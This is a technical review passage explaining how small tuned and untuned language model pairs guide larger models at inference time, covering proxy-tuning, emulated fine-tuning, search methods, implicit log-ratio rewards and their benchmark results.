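# How small language models steer or correct large ones at inference time

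## What does it mean for a small model to steer or correct a large one?

Steering a large language model with a small one means changing what the large model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The small model works at inference time, while the large model is producing text. It can alter the scores used to pick the large model's next word, choose among several candidate answers, rewrite a finished answer, or write part of the text that the large model then continues. Developers want this mainly because a small model costs far less to train than a large one. AI safety researchers are also interested because a less capable system is directing a more capable one, and people may one day be directing AI that is more capable than they are.

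### From scores to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits s into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the last logit would change the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Several methods in this field depend on the fact that a modest change to the logits can make an unlikely token as likely as the top one.

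The program running the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until a token marking the end comes up. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. If an answer has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in turn, the answer as a whole has probability 0.18. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

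log P(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Any language model can compute this sum for any text, including text that another model wrote. Two models with different vocabularies split the same sentence into different tokens, so their scores cannot be compared token by token, but each model can still score the whole sentence.

### What tuning does, and why one might avoid it

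Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast, varied collection of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller, curated set of example answers. Preference tuning follows, using judgements about which of two answers is better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, limits the change. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model.

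The later stages matter a great deal to a user. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, gave open-ended instructions to Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, or weights ("70B" for short). The base model won 3.7% of comparisons against a reference answer, and Meta's tuned chat version won 90.4%. One common hypothesis is that knowledge and skill come from pretraining while fine-tuning mostly filters them. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested it by combining pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another. If the hypothesis is roughly right, a small model might learn the filtering with little compute and then apply it to a large one.

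The most common reason for leaving the large model untuned is that tuning takes too many resources. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, estimate that tuning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of their 7B helper model, and tuning it with RLHF takes 22.5 times, assuming all the models used in RLHF are the same size. Often tuning isn't an option because the owner keeps the weights private. People also want different things from a model, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, point out that nobody can train a new large model for each person's preferences. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) adds that tuning produces a static model that can suffer from mode collapse, a loss of variety in its answers.

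Tuning can also damage a model. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) tuned a 3B model on general preferences. Its scores as an assistant rose, but its scores on mathematics and code fell. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

Inference-time guidance replaces a one-off training run with extra computation on every answer. For a heavily used model, this may add up to more computation than the training would have taken.

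### Where a small model can intervene

P_L is the large model, whose weights stay frozen. Many methods use two versions of a small model, P_S before tuning and P_S+ after it. The log-ratio, log P_S+ minus log P_S, measures how much more likely tuning made a given token or text. The next section shows why it can serve as an implicit reward, a score for how good the text is.

The methods differ in where they apply the small model's help, and this decides what access to the large model they need.

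Changing the next-token scores requires the most from the large model's owner. In Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning, the user subtracts the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's and adds the difference, the logit offset, to the large model's logits before the softmax. This doesn't require access to the large model's weights, but it does require its logits for the entire vocabulary at every step, and both small models must share that vocabulary. Commercial interfaces may offer much less. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and would not continue a partly written answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. *PITA* (2025) also adjusts the next-token distribution at every step, using a small guidance model that learns from preferences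 without a separate reward model.

Small models can steer a large one by choosing among its sampled outputs, without access to its probabilities. In best-of-N, the large model writes N complete answers and the user keeps the one that the small models score highest. The small models read ordinary text, so they need not share the large model's vocabulary. Chunk-level beam search, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, makes the choice every few tokens. The large model writes several short continuations, the search keeps the best-scored partial answers, and the large model continues from those. This requires an interface that accepts a partial answer and continues from it. Zhou and colleagues did this with another version of GPT-3.5, but used long chunks of 100 tokens because the interface reprocessed the whole text at each call.

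Selection can only pick from what the large model is able to produce, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats as a fundamental limitation of sampling methods. Sampling more candidates makes a good one more likely to appear, but *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) warns that the delay and memory use soon become prohibitive.

Rewriting the large model's answer requires the least access to that model. A corrector, a separate and usually small model, takes the question and the answer as input and writes a revised answer. Ji and colleagues applied the same correctors to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights they could not see. Because the user reads the corrector's text, the corrector has to write well enough to preserve what was good in the original answer.

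In the remaining approach, the small model writes some of the text that the large model continues. Song and colleagues have a tuned 3B model draft the opening of an answer before a large base model takes over. Their method requires access to the large model's probabilities for the drafted tokens, because the switch happens once the average of those probabilities over a short window passes a threshold. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two models take turns extending a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and the large model then gives the answer. The models exchange only text, so they can come from different developers, but the user must be able to insert text into the large model's reasoning and have the model continue from there.

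*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) also covers methods that edit a model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes. These methods require access to the model's internals and don't have to involve a small language model.

Weight extrapolation often appears in the same company because of its name, and it works quite differently. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, take one model's weights before and after preference tuning, θ₀ and θ₁, and move further along the same line:

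θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The constant α sets the size of the edit. The edit happens once, before inference, and the resulting model runs on its own. No small model is involved, because both checkpoints are the same size. The method needs full access to both sets of weights, which rules out closed models and many open ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen had published the final tuned weights without the intermediate checkpoint.

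### Three meanings of "weak"

Most of these methods carry the label "weak-to-strong", and the authors who use it do not all mean the same thing by "weak".

"Small" sometimes means having fewer parameters than the model being guided. The sizes involved had grown a good deal by 2026. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to guide models of up to 8 billion. In the larger experiments of Liang and colleagues in 2026, the guide has 276 billion parameters and the model it guides has 975 billion.

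"Weak" can also mean scoring lower on the benchmark in question, which smaller models don't always do. On the open-ended instructions mentioned above, the tuned 7B Llama 2 model won 82.5% of comparisons, while the untuned 70B model won 3.7%. The small model is much stronger by this measure, so it is not very surprising that it can help the large one. The 7B guides that Zhou and colleagues used on a different instruction benchmark were both smaller and lower-scoring than the model they guided. They won only about 10% of comparisons but still raised a tuned 70B model's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9%.

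Zheng and colleagues use "weak" to mean less aligned, or less far along in training towards human preferences. Song and colleagues nearly reverse this. Their "weak" model is small but well aligned, and their "strong" model is a capable base model with no preference tuning.

When a small tuned model improves a large untuned one, it passes on good behaviour that the large model lacked. Improving a large model that already does better than the small one is harder, and more relevant to whether people could direct AI more capable than themselves.

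In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels produced by weaker models. The strong models then outperformed the weaker ones, a result they named "weak-to-strong generalization". Unlike inference-time methods, their procedure changes the strong model's weights.

### Two ways of keeping score

Liu and colleagues report their main result as the percentage of the gap closed, which is the gain from guidance over the untuned large model divided by the gain from tuning the large model directly. A value of 0% means that guidance didn't improve the score, and 100% means that it did as well as direct tuning. For the 70B Llama 2 model guided by a 7B pair, they report an average of 88% over five tests. The first four columns below show their scores, and the last two are calculated from them.

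| Test | Small tuned | Large untuned | Large guided | Large tuned | Gap closed by guidance | Gap closed by the small tuned model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 91% |
| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 32% |
| Toxic output (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 52% |
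| Misleading questions, free answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 107% |

Results vary widely around the average. The average also makes the method look more effective than it is, because it is measured from a base model that barely follows instructions. The small tuned model alone already closes about 76% of the gap on average. Adding the large model raises this to 88%, and the improvement is most visible in arithmetic.

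Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by scoring the small tuned model as 0% and the large tuned model as 100%. On that scale, the arithmetic result is 31% instead of 53%. Burns and colleagues also set 0% at the weak supervisor in their "performance gap recovered" measure. Readers therefore need to know where each scale starts before comparing percentages from different papers.

All these ratios require a directly tuned large model for comparison, which often doesn't exist. Zhou and colleagues used ready-made pairs of small models from the internet for their instruction-following tests and could not have reproduced the same tuning on a 70B model. Without such a comparison, studies tend to report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge and gives the probability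 that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference, with terms for the model answering, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

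The correction needs a model's answers to vary in length. If nearly all of them are long, the regression has little basis for estimating how short ones would have scored. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

A deeper problem is that the score depends on one model's judgments. GPT-4 Turbo judged the guided answers, and Zephyr, one of the small guides that Zhou and colleagues used, was trained on GPT-4's preference labels from the UltraFeedback dataset. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a closer match to the preferences of GPT-4 models, and controlling for length does not correct for this.

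## Why can the difference between two small models guide a large one?

The log-ratio, log P_S+ minus log P_S, is useful to a large model only if it measures how good a text is, and not just how the small models write. There is a mathematical argument that it does, which treats tuning as an optimisation problem and works backwards from the solution to the reward.

### Recovering the reward from the tuned model

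Suppose a developer has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good answer y is as a reply to prompt x. Tuning the small model P_S on this reward means looking for the distribution P over answers that maximises

E_P[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P ‖ P_S)

E_P is the average over answers drawn from P. KL(P ‖ P_S), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log P(y | x) − log P_S(y | x) over the same answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β penalizes departures from P_S more heavily. RLHF optimizes this objective directly, and DPO targets the same optimum using preference data.

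The problem has an exact solution. Define

P*(y | x) = P_S(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(P ‖ P*). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is at its best, zero, when P equals P*. So the ideal tuned model multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. If P_S gives a good answer (reward 1) and a bad answer (reward 0) 50% each, the tuned model gives the good one 73% with β = 1, and 88% with β = 0.5.

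Now assume that P_S+ really is this optimum, and take logarithms:

log P_S+(y | x) − log P_S(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The log-ratio equals the reward multiplied by 1/β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, but scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* that nobody can work out β or the size of the original reward from the two checkpoints alone. Anyone applying the log-ratio to another model therefore has to find a suitable strength by trial.

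The equation also applies to models tuned without a reward, such as those with only supervised fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues note that any tuned model is the optimum for some reward. If the reward is defined as β times the log-ratio, the equation holds automatically. This makes the method very general but doesn't guarantee quality, because a badly tuned pair also has an implicit reward, which gives high scores to the faults that tuning introduced.

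Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities from the tuned model's removes preferences that have nothing to do with quality. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, give an example from an airline customer-service test, in which a model correctly refuses to cancel a booking. The tuned model assigned low log-probabilities to the correct commands to the booking system, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The untuned model assigned them even lower ones, so the log-ratio was positive.

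### Scoring an unfinished answer

Like an answer's log-probability, the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, so its running total gives a score for any partial answer. This score may not be useful before the answer is finished, since the reward applies to the whole answer.

To see why it is, start from the fact that the probability of a partial answer is the total probability of all the complete answers that begin with it. A line of algebra then gives, for any two models,

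P_S+(partial) / P_S(partial) = average of P_S+(y) / P_S(y)

where the average is over the complete answers y that P_S would write from that point. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove this identity, which doesn't require the tuned model to be optimal. If it is optimal, we can replace the ratio on the right with exp(r/β)/Z(x) and get

β · (running log-ratio) = V_S(partial) − V_S(prompt)

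V_S(partial) = β · log E[exp(r/β)], averaged over P_S's completions

V_S is a value in the reinforcement learning sense, an estimate of how well the response will turn out given the text so far. The running log-ratio therefore measures how much this estimate has risen since the prompt.

The average inside V_S gives extra weight to the best completions, and a smaller β increases that weight. Suppose P_S would succeed 20% of the time from some point, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With β = 10, V_S is 0.21, close to the plain average of 0.2. With β = 1 it is 0.30, and with β = 0.1 it is 0.84, close to the best case of 1.

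Zhou and colleagues instead describe the value as the expected reward if the tuned small model finishes the answer, minus the KL penalty. In both descriptions a small model finishes the answer, and the two are compatible, since *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) shows that an average weighted towards the best of the reference model's completions equals one weighted towards the worst of the optimal model's completions.

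Each token's term is then the change in value that the token brings about. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach this result by treating each token as an action in reinforcement learning, where this change is called the advantage. They illustrate it with a summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation. After tuning a 2.8B model with DPO on judgements of whole summaries, they took a correct summary and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a "management position". The log-ratios changed noticeably at the wrong words and barely elsewhere. The paper gives only a few such examples.

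In a larger test, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was right, and tuned an 8B Llama model on these labels. They used the log-ratio to score every step of new solutions, and ranked each solution by its worst step. Choosing the top-ranked of 64 solutions raised the accuracy of a 70B Llama model from 63.2% to 72.2%, although the small tuned model solved only 25.8% of the problems itself.

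That result is weaker evidence for the log-ratio than it seems. The 70B model still reached 71.0% when Yuan and colleagues scored the same solutions with the original 8B model's log-probabilities, without further tuning or subtraction. Subtracting the reference also made little difference after they tuned the 8B model, since accuracy was 73.2% without the subtraction. The extra tuning mattered far more for a weaker 7B model. Its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 28.8% with the log-ratio and to 18.4% with the original model's log-probabilities. The 8B model had already been preference-tuned before the experiment, which may be why its probabilities were informative on their own.

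The value argument needs some adjustment for agents, models that act over many turns by calling tools or talking to users. An agent's prospects can change for reasons unrelated to the action it chose, such as a website going down. Oh and colleagues show that the log-ratios then no longer add up to the reward, because these chance changes don't cancel. Each log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage exactly. It measures how good the action was given what the agent could have expected, which is arguably more useful for judging the agent.

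### Replacing the reference model

So far both models have been small. But nothing in the objective requires the model that defines the reward to be the one that the KL penalty protects. Put the small pair's implicit reward into the same problem with the large model P_L as the reference, and the optimum becomes

P(y | x) ∝ P_L(y | x) · P_S+(y | x) / P_S(y | x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the constant that depends on the prompt cancels in the normalisation. P_S defines the reward, while P_L keeps the answers close to what the large model would write. Zhou and colleagues describe this separation as decoupling the reference models. Users can strengthen or weaken the guidance by raising the ratio P_S+/P_S to a power.

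If P_S+ is the optimum for a reward r at some β, the formula gives the distribution that tuning the large model on r at the same β would produce. In this sense, a small pair can stand in for tuning the large model. The match is exact for complete answers, however much the models differ in size.

No one can sample from this distribution directly, because normalising it means summing over every possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning instead applies the ratio to the probability of each possible next token and normalises over the vocabulary, which they acknowledge is an approximation. Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning works the same way.

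### Whose prospects does the log-ratio measure?

Repeating the argument about partial answers with P_L in place of P_S gives the exact token-by-token guidance for the large model. Its probability for each candidate token should be multiplied by exp(V_L/β), where V_L is the value after that token, averaged over the completions the large model would write. The small pair instead supplies V_S, the value averaged over the small model's completions. The two values lead to the same choice only if the difference between them is the same for every candidate token.

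This mismatch is inferred from the identity in Yuan and colleagues' paper, which does not report it as a result. It also fits Rafailov and colleagues' reading of proxy-tuning, because the advantage that their formula adds to the large model's token probabilities comes from the small pair.

An invented example shows how this guidance can go wrong. Suppose a mathematics problem can be solved by method A or method B, and both untuned models choose each method half the time. Method A is better for a model that can carry it out. The large model succeeds with it 90% of the time and the small model 20%. With method B, both succeed 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β = 1.

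For the small model, the average of exp(r) is 0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34 after A and 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86 after B. Tuning therefore moves the small model towards B, and it chooses A with probability 1.34 / (1.34 + 1.86), or 42%. Since the large model also started at 50/50, adding the small pair's log-ratio to its scores takes it to 42% as well. But the large model's own average after A is 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55, so it ought to move towards A instead, choosing it with probability 2.55 / (2.55 + 1.86), or 58%.

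| Large model | Chooses A | Succeeds after A | Succeeds after B | Succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Guided at each step | 42% | 96% | 73% | 83% |
| True optimum | 58% | 96% | 73% | 86% |

Overall success still rises by about 13 of the possible 16 points because the guidance at the second step is exactly right. Nothing remains to be written after that step, so the small pair's log-ratio reflects only the reward. If the small pair had guided only the first step, success would have fallen from 70% to about 67%.

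Scoring complete answers avoids the problem. The small pair gives a log-ratio of about −0.18 for choosing A and then +0.70 for succeeding, compared with +0.15 and +0.38 for B. Both routes to success total about 0.53, and both routes to failure total about −0.47. The difference between success and failure is therefore 1, which is the reward. The low score for choosing a method that the small model can't handle is offset by a high score for succeeding with it. Normalising at each step loses this compensation, because the high score comes after the choice between A and B has been made.

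Best-of-N compares complete answers, so it avoids the mismatch, though it needs enough samples to include a good answer. Chunk-level beam search avoids it only partly. It discards partial answers according to V_S, so it might drop a promising start that only the large model could finish.

How much the mismatch between the two models matters depends on the task. If the reward is for a polite tone, a small model's chance of earning it after a given word is probably close to a large model's. The mismatch is more of a concern in mathematics, where the large model can often finish arguments that the small one can't. Zhou and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern when their small GPT-2 pair guided larger GPT-2 models. Adjusting every token worked best for writing positive film reviews, given a well-chosen strength, but chunk-level search did better at summarising Reddit posts. They suggest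 that changing sentiment mostly requires swapping single words, while improving a summary requires changing longer stretches of text. The mismatch may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Training a value model on the large model's own completions could remove the mismatch. But Zhou and colleagues warn that training one from scratch can be as hard as fine-tuning a large model, the work that the small pair was meant to avoid.

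### Is the tuned model near its optimum?

The derivation also assumed that P_S+ solves the tuning problem, but real training uses limited data and stops after a limited number of steps. Oh and colleagues make the same assumption about public models and call it "barely falsifiable", because developers rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to check it.

Yuan and colleagues' mathematics model gives some reason for doubt. If it were at the optimum for a reward of correctness, it would solve more problems than it did before tuning. Instead, the share it solved fell from 45.2% to 25.8%, even though its log-ratio ranked other models' solutions well. One explanation is that some wrong solutions have extremely high log-ratios. The original model would almost never write them, so they wouldn't appear among 64 samples, but the tuned model would write them often. If so, the log-ratio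 is a good score for ordinary answers, but optimising very hard for it can favour wrong ones. A later section covers this problem, which is called over-optimisation.

The choice of P_S, the "before" model, also matters. Public pairs often skip a stage of training, so the log-ratio mixes several changes. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by training a 3B model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so they knew the true starting model. For each of 64 puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and used the log-ratio to choose one. With the true starting model as the reference, they picked a successful attempt every time. With an earlier base model as the reference, they did only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random. On FrozenLake, a game in which moves go wrong 20% of the time, the choice of reference made little difference, and all versions fell well short of the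 best possible score.

### Does the reward carry over to a larger model?

Even a perfectly recovered reward may be wrong for a larger model. Suppose developers tune a small model to say "I don't know" whenever it can't answer a question. The implicit reward will then favour "I don't know" on questions that the large model could answer, so transferring that reward would make the large model less useful.

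The evidence that rewards transfer between models is encouraging but limited. Oh and colleagues used a 4B Gemma model and its base version to predict which of 50 airline tasks two other models had completed. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. The small pair's AUROC was 0.75 on a 9B model's attempts and 0.73 on a 14B model's. These figures are rough because they come from only 50 tasks.

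Feng and colleagues tested whether a small pair's reward transfers by training larger models on the pair's log-ratio. This method uses the same reward as inference-time guidance but changes the larger model's weights. Their tuned 1.5B model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while a 7B model scored 56.7% before this training. Training the 7B model to imitate the small tuned model lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the log-ratio instead raised its score to 63.1%. Training on the log-ratio also raised a 4B model's score from 72.5% to 77.6%. A small pair can therefore provide a useful reward for models that already outperform both of its members.

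The log-ratio becomes less reliable as the text moves away from what the small models would write. If both give a passage very low probability, the log-ratio can be large without meaning much. Feng and colleagues suspect this happened when they trained a 1.7B model on responses of up to 6,000 tokens instead of 2,000. Training on the longer responses moved the model further in the direction the log-ratio favoured, but its accuracy after the same number of training steps was lower (45.6% compared with 48.8%).

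## What happens when that difference is added to the large model's token scores?

The most direct way to use the log-ratio is to apply it every time the large model picks a token. The large model and both small ones read the same text, and the program combines their logits:

P(next token) = softmax(s_L + s_S+ − s_S)

Here s_L stands for the large model's logits, s_S+ for the tuned small model's, and s_S for the untuned small model's. All three models receive the chosen token as input before the next step.

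A model's logits differ from its log-probabilities by the same amount for every token, and shifting all logits equally doesn't change the softmax output. Adding the logit offset, s_S+ − s_S, therefore has the same effect as adding each token's log-ratio.

### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the large model gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The small model gives them 2, 0 and 0 before tuning and 1, 1 and 0 after. The offset is −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C. Adding it changes the large model's logits to 1, 2 and 0, so A and B swap probabilities.

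| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untuned | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Small, tuned | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Large, unguided | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Large, guided | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The tuned small model gives A and B about the same probability, yet the guided large model clearly favours B. This is because the method adds the change that tuning made to the small model's scores, and that change strongly favoured B. Averaging the large model's probabilities with the tuned small model's would have left A ahead, at 0.54 to 0.33.

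Where tuning did not change the small model's token scores, the offset is zero and the large model's scores stay the same. A small model can therefore change a large one's behaviour without overwriting the large model's knowledge. This works only if gaps in the small model's knowledge affect its scores equally before and after tuning, so that the subtraction cancels their effect.

### Where the formula came from

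Liu, Sap and colleagues introduced this arithmetic in 2021 under the name DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts". The formula adds the scores of one model, which they called the expert, and subtracts those of another, which they called the anti-expert. Research of this kind mostly tried to control single attributes of a text, such as avoiding toxic language or giving it a positive tone.

Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses subtraction for a different purpose. It subtracts a small model's log-probabilities, multiplied by a constant, from a large model's. This favours tokens to which the large model assigns much higher probability than the small one does, on the theory that these reflect what the larger model has learned. Neither model needs special tuning.

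The formula above combines the two ideas. Liu and colleagues point out that its terms can be regrouped as s_S+ + (s_L − s_S). In this form, the method starts from the tuned small model and adds the contrast between a large and a small untuned model. The resulting scores are identical, but this form makes some of the method's failures easier to understand because it leads us to ask what the large model contributes.

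### What comes from size and what comes from tuning

Mitchell and colleagues derived the same formula in 2023 from the reward argument in the previous section. They called it emulated fine-tuning and used it to find out which abilities depend on the scale of pretraining and which on the scale of tuning.

One of the paper's examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The tuned small model has learned to answer with a place but can't identify the right one. The untuned small model also gives a high probability to his year of birth, so the difference between the two models' scores favors places over years. The large untuned model has stored the facts but doesn't reliably answer the question asked. Adding the difference to its scores steers it to the correct city.

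The experiment used three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests to a chatbot and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it.

Adding a small pair's offset to a large untuned model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one, and improved helpfulness by less. Adding a large pair's offset to a small untuned model mostly improved helpfulness. This supports the idea that a model gets its knowledge mainly from pretraining, and it suggests that a small pair can transfer a good part of what tuning does without limiting the large model to the small one's knowledge.

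The factual scores are rough, though. On a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so GPT-4 was more accurate than the hurried annotators but still far from perfect.

Because the guidance is a sum, users can also mix several offsets. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then weighted their log-ratios in different proportions. Changing the weights smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining. Replacing the untuned 7B model with a 70B one improved the whole range of trade-offs.

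Running three models for every token takes more computation than running one, but when the large model is far bigger than the small ones, it accounts for nearly all of the computation. Mitchell and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding. The tuned small model writes a short block of tokens, the other two models process the whole block at once, and the program keeps the tokens up to the first one that the full formula would have chosen differently. This doesn't change the output. On the Reddit questions, blocks of eight tokens raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for a 70B model sampled alone without speculative decoding.

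This speed-up is possible because the tuned small model and the guided large model agree on most tokens. In one answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the large model made a big difference at only a few points, including the calorie count.

### Proxy-tuning and its limits

Liu and colleagues (2024) turned the formula into a practical alternative to tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks with Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models. The 88% average from the first section is for general chat tuning at 70B. Individual results ranged from 53% for arithmetic to 121% for open-ended answers to misleading questions. The 13B model averaged 91%.

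A guided model can beat a directly tuned one on misleading questions by giving more truthful answers. The guided 70B model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for Meta's tuned version. More frequent refusals can't explain much of the difference. Declining to answer counts as truthful on this test, but the share of informative answers was only slightly lower for the guided model, at 92.8% against 93.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while guidance leaves its weights unchanged.

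In the 13B model, the tokens that the offset changed most on the misleading questions often appeared in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". In arithmetic, guidance raised the model's probability for the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of an equation, which specifies the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, which gives the result. Both findings fit the view that tuning mostly changes a model's style and how it lays out its reasoning.

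If so, guidance should do worse when tuning teaches the small model a lot of new material. Liu and colleagues tested this with Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on large amounts of code. They also tuned their own 7B guides for two narrow tasks, trivia questions and the same arithmetic problems. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Test | Large model | Small tuned (7B) | Large untuned | Large guided | Large tuned | Gap closed |
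|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 13B | 68.9 | 33.7 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% |
| Writing Python functions | 70B | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Stack Overflow problems | 13B | 53.6 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% |
| Stack Overflow problems | 70B | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |
| Trivia | 13B | 55.8 | 36.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% |
| Trivia | 70B | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
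| Arithmetic | 13B | 40.6 | 6.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% |
| Arithmetic | 70B | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% |

On code, the guided large model did worse than the 7B guide alone in three of the four comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain this with the regrouped formula, in which the guided model is the 7B code model plus the difference in token scores between a large and a small general-purpose model. They suspect that extra general pretraining doesn't help a model that is already specialised.

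That explanation can't be complete, because larger models did far better when Meta trained them on code directly. The tuned 70B model scored 89.2 on Python functions, against 68.9 for the tuned 7B model. Size clearly helps with code, but apparently the large model has to be trained directly, because an offset from a 7B pair can carry only what a 7B model learned.

The task-specific guides did much better than the general chat guide. On arithmetic, the task-specific guide closed 76% of the gap at 70B, compared with 53% for the chat guide. The arithmetic guide had also learned an unusual convention from its training data, writing four hash signs before the final answer. The guided large models did this in more than 99.7% of their answers, so the offset can make a token with near-zero probability the most likely one.

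In all but one of these tests, the guide was already better than the untuned large model. The exception was GPT-3.5, which Liu and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions about recent news. They trained a 7B model on articles they had retrieved for those questions, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the offset raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. This gain is small but statistically significant over about 3,500 questions. The offset came from the trained and untrained versions of the 7B model, both much less accurate than GPT-3.5 on this test.

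### Long reasoning

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call ThinkLogit. They found that a very small guide can induce some of the behaviour of a model tuned to reason at length, even though that behaviour spans thousands of tokens and includes trying other approaches, going back over earlier steps and checking results.

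The large model was Qwen2.5-32B, which normally gives short solutions. The guide was a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The guide's untuned counterpart was the mathematics model DeepSeek had started from. When the large model was about to continue with a word such as "Now" or "We", the offset could make "Wait" the top choice instead, and the large model then went back to check what it had written.

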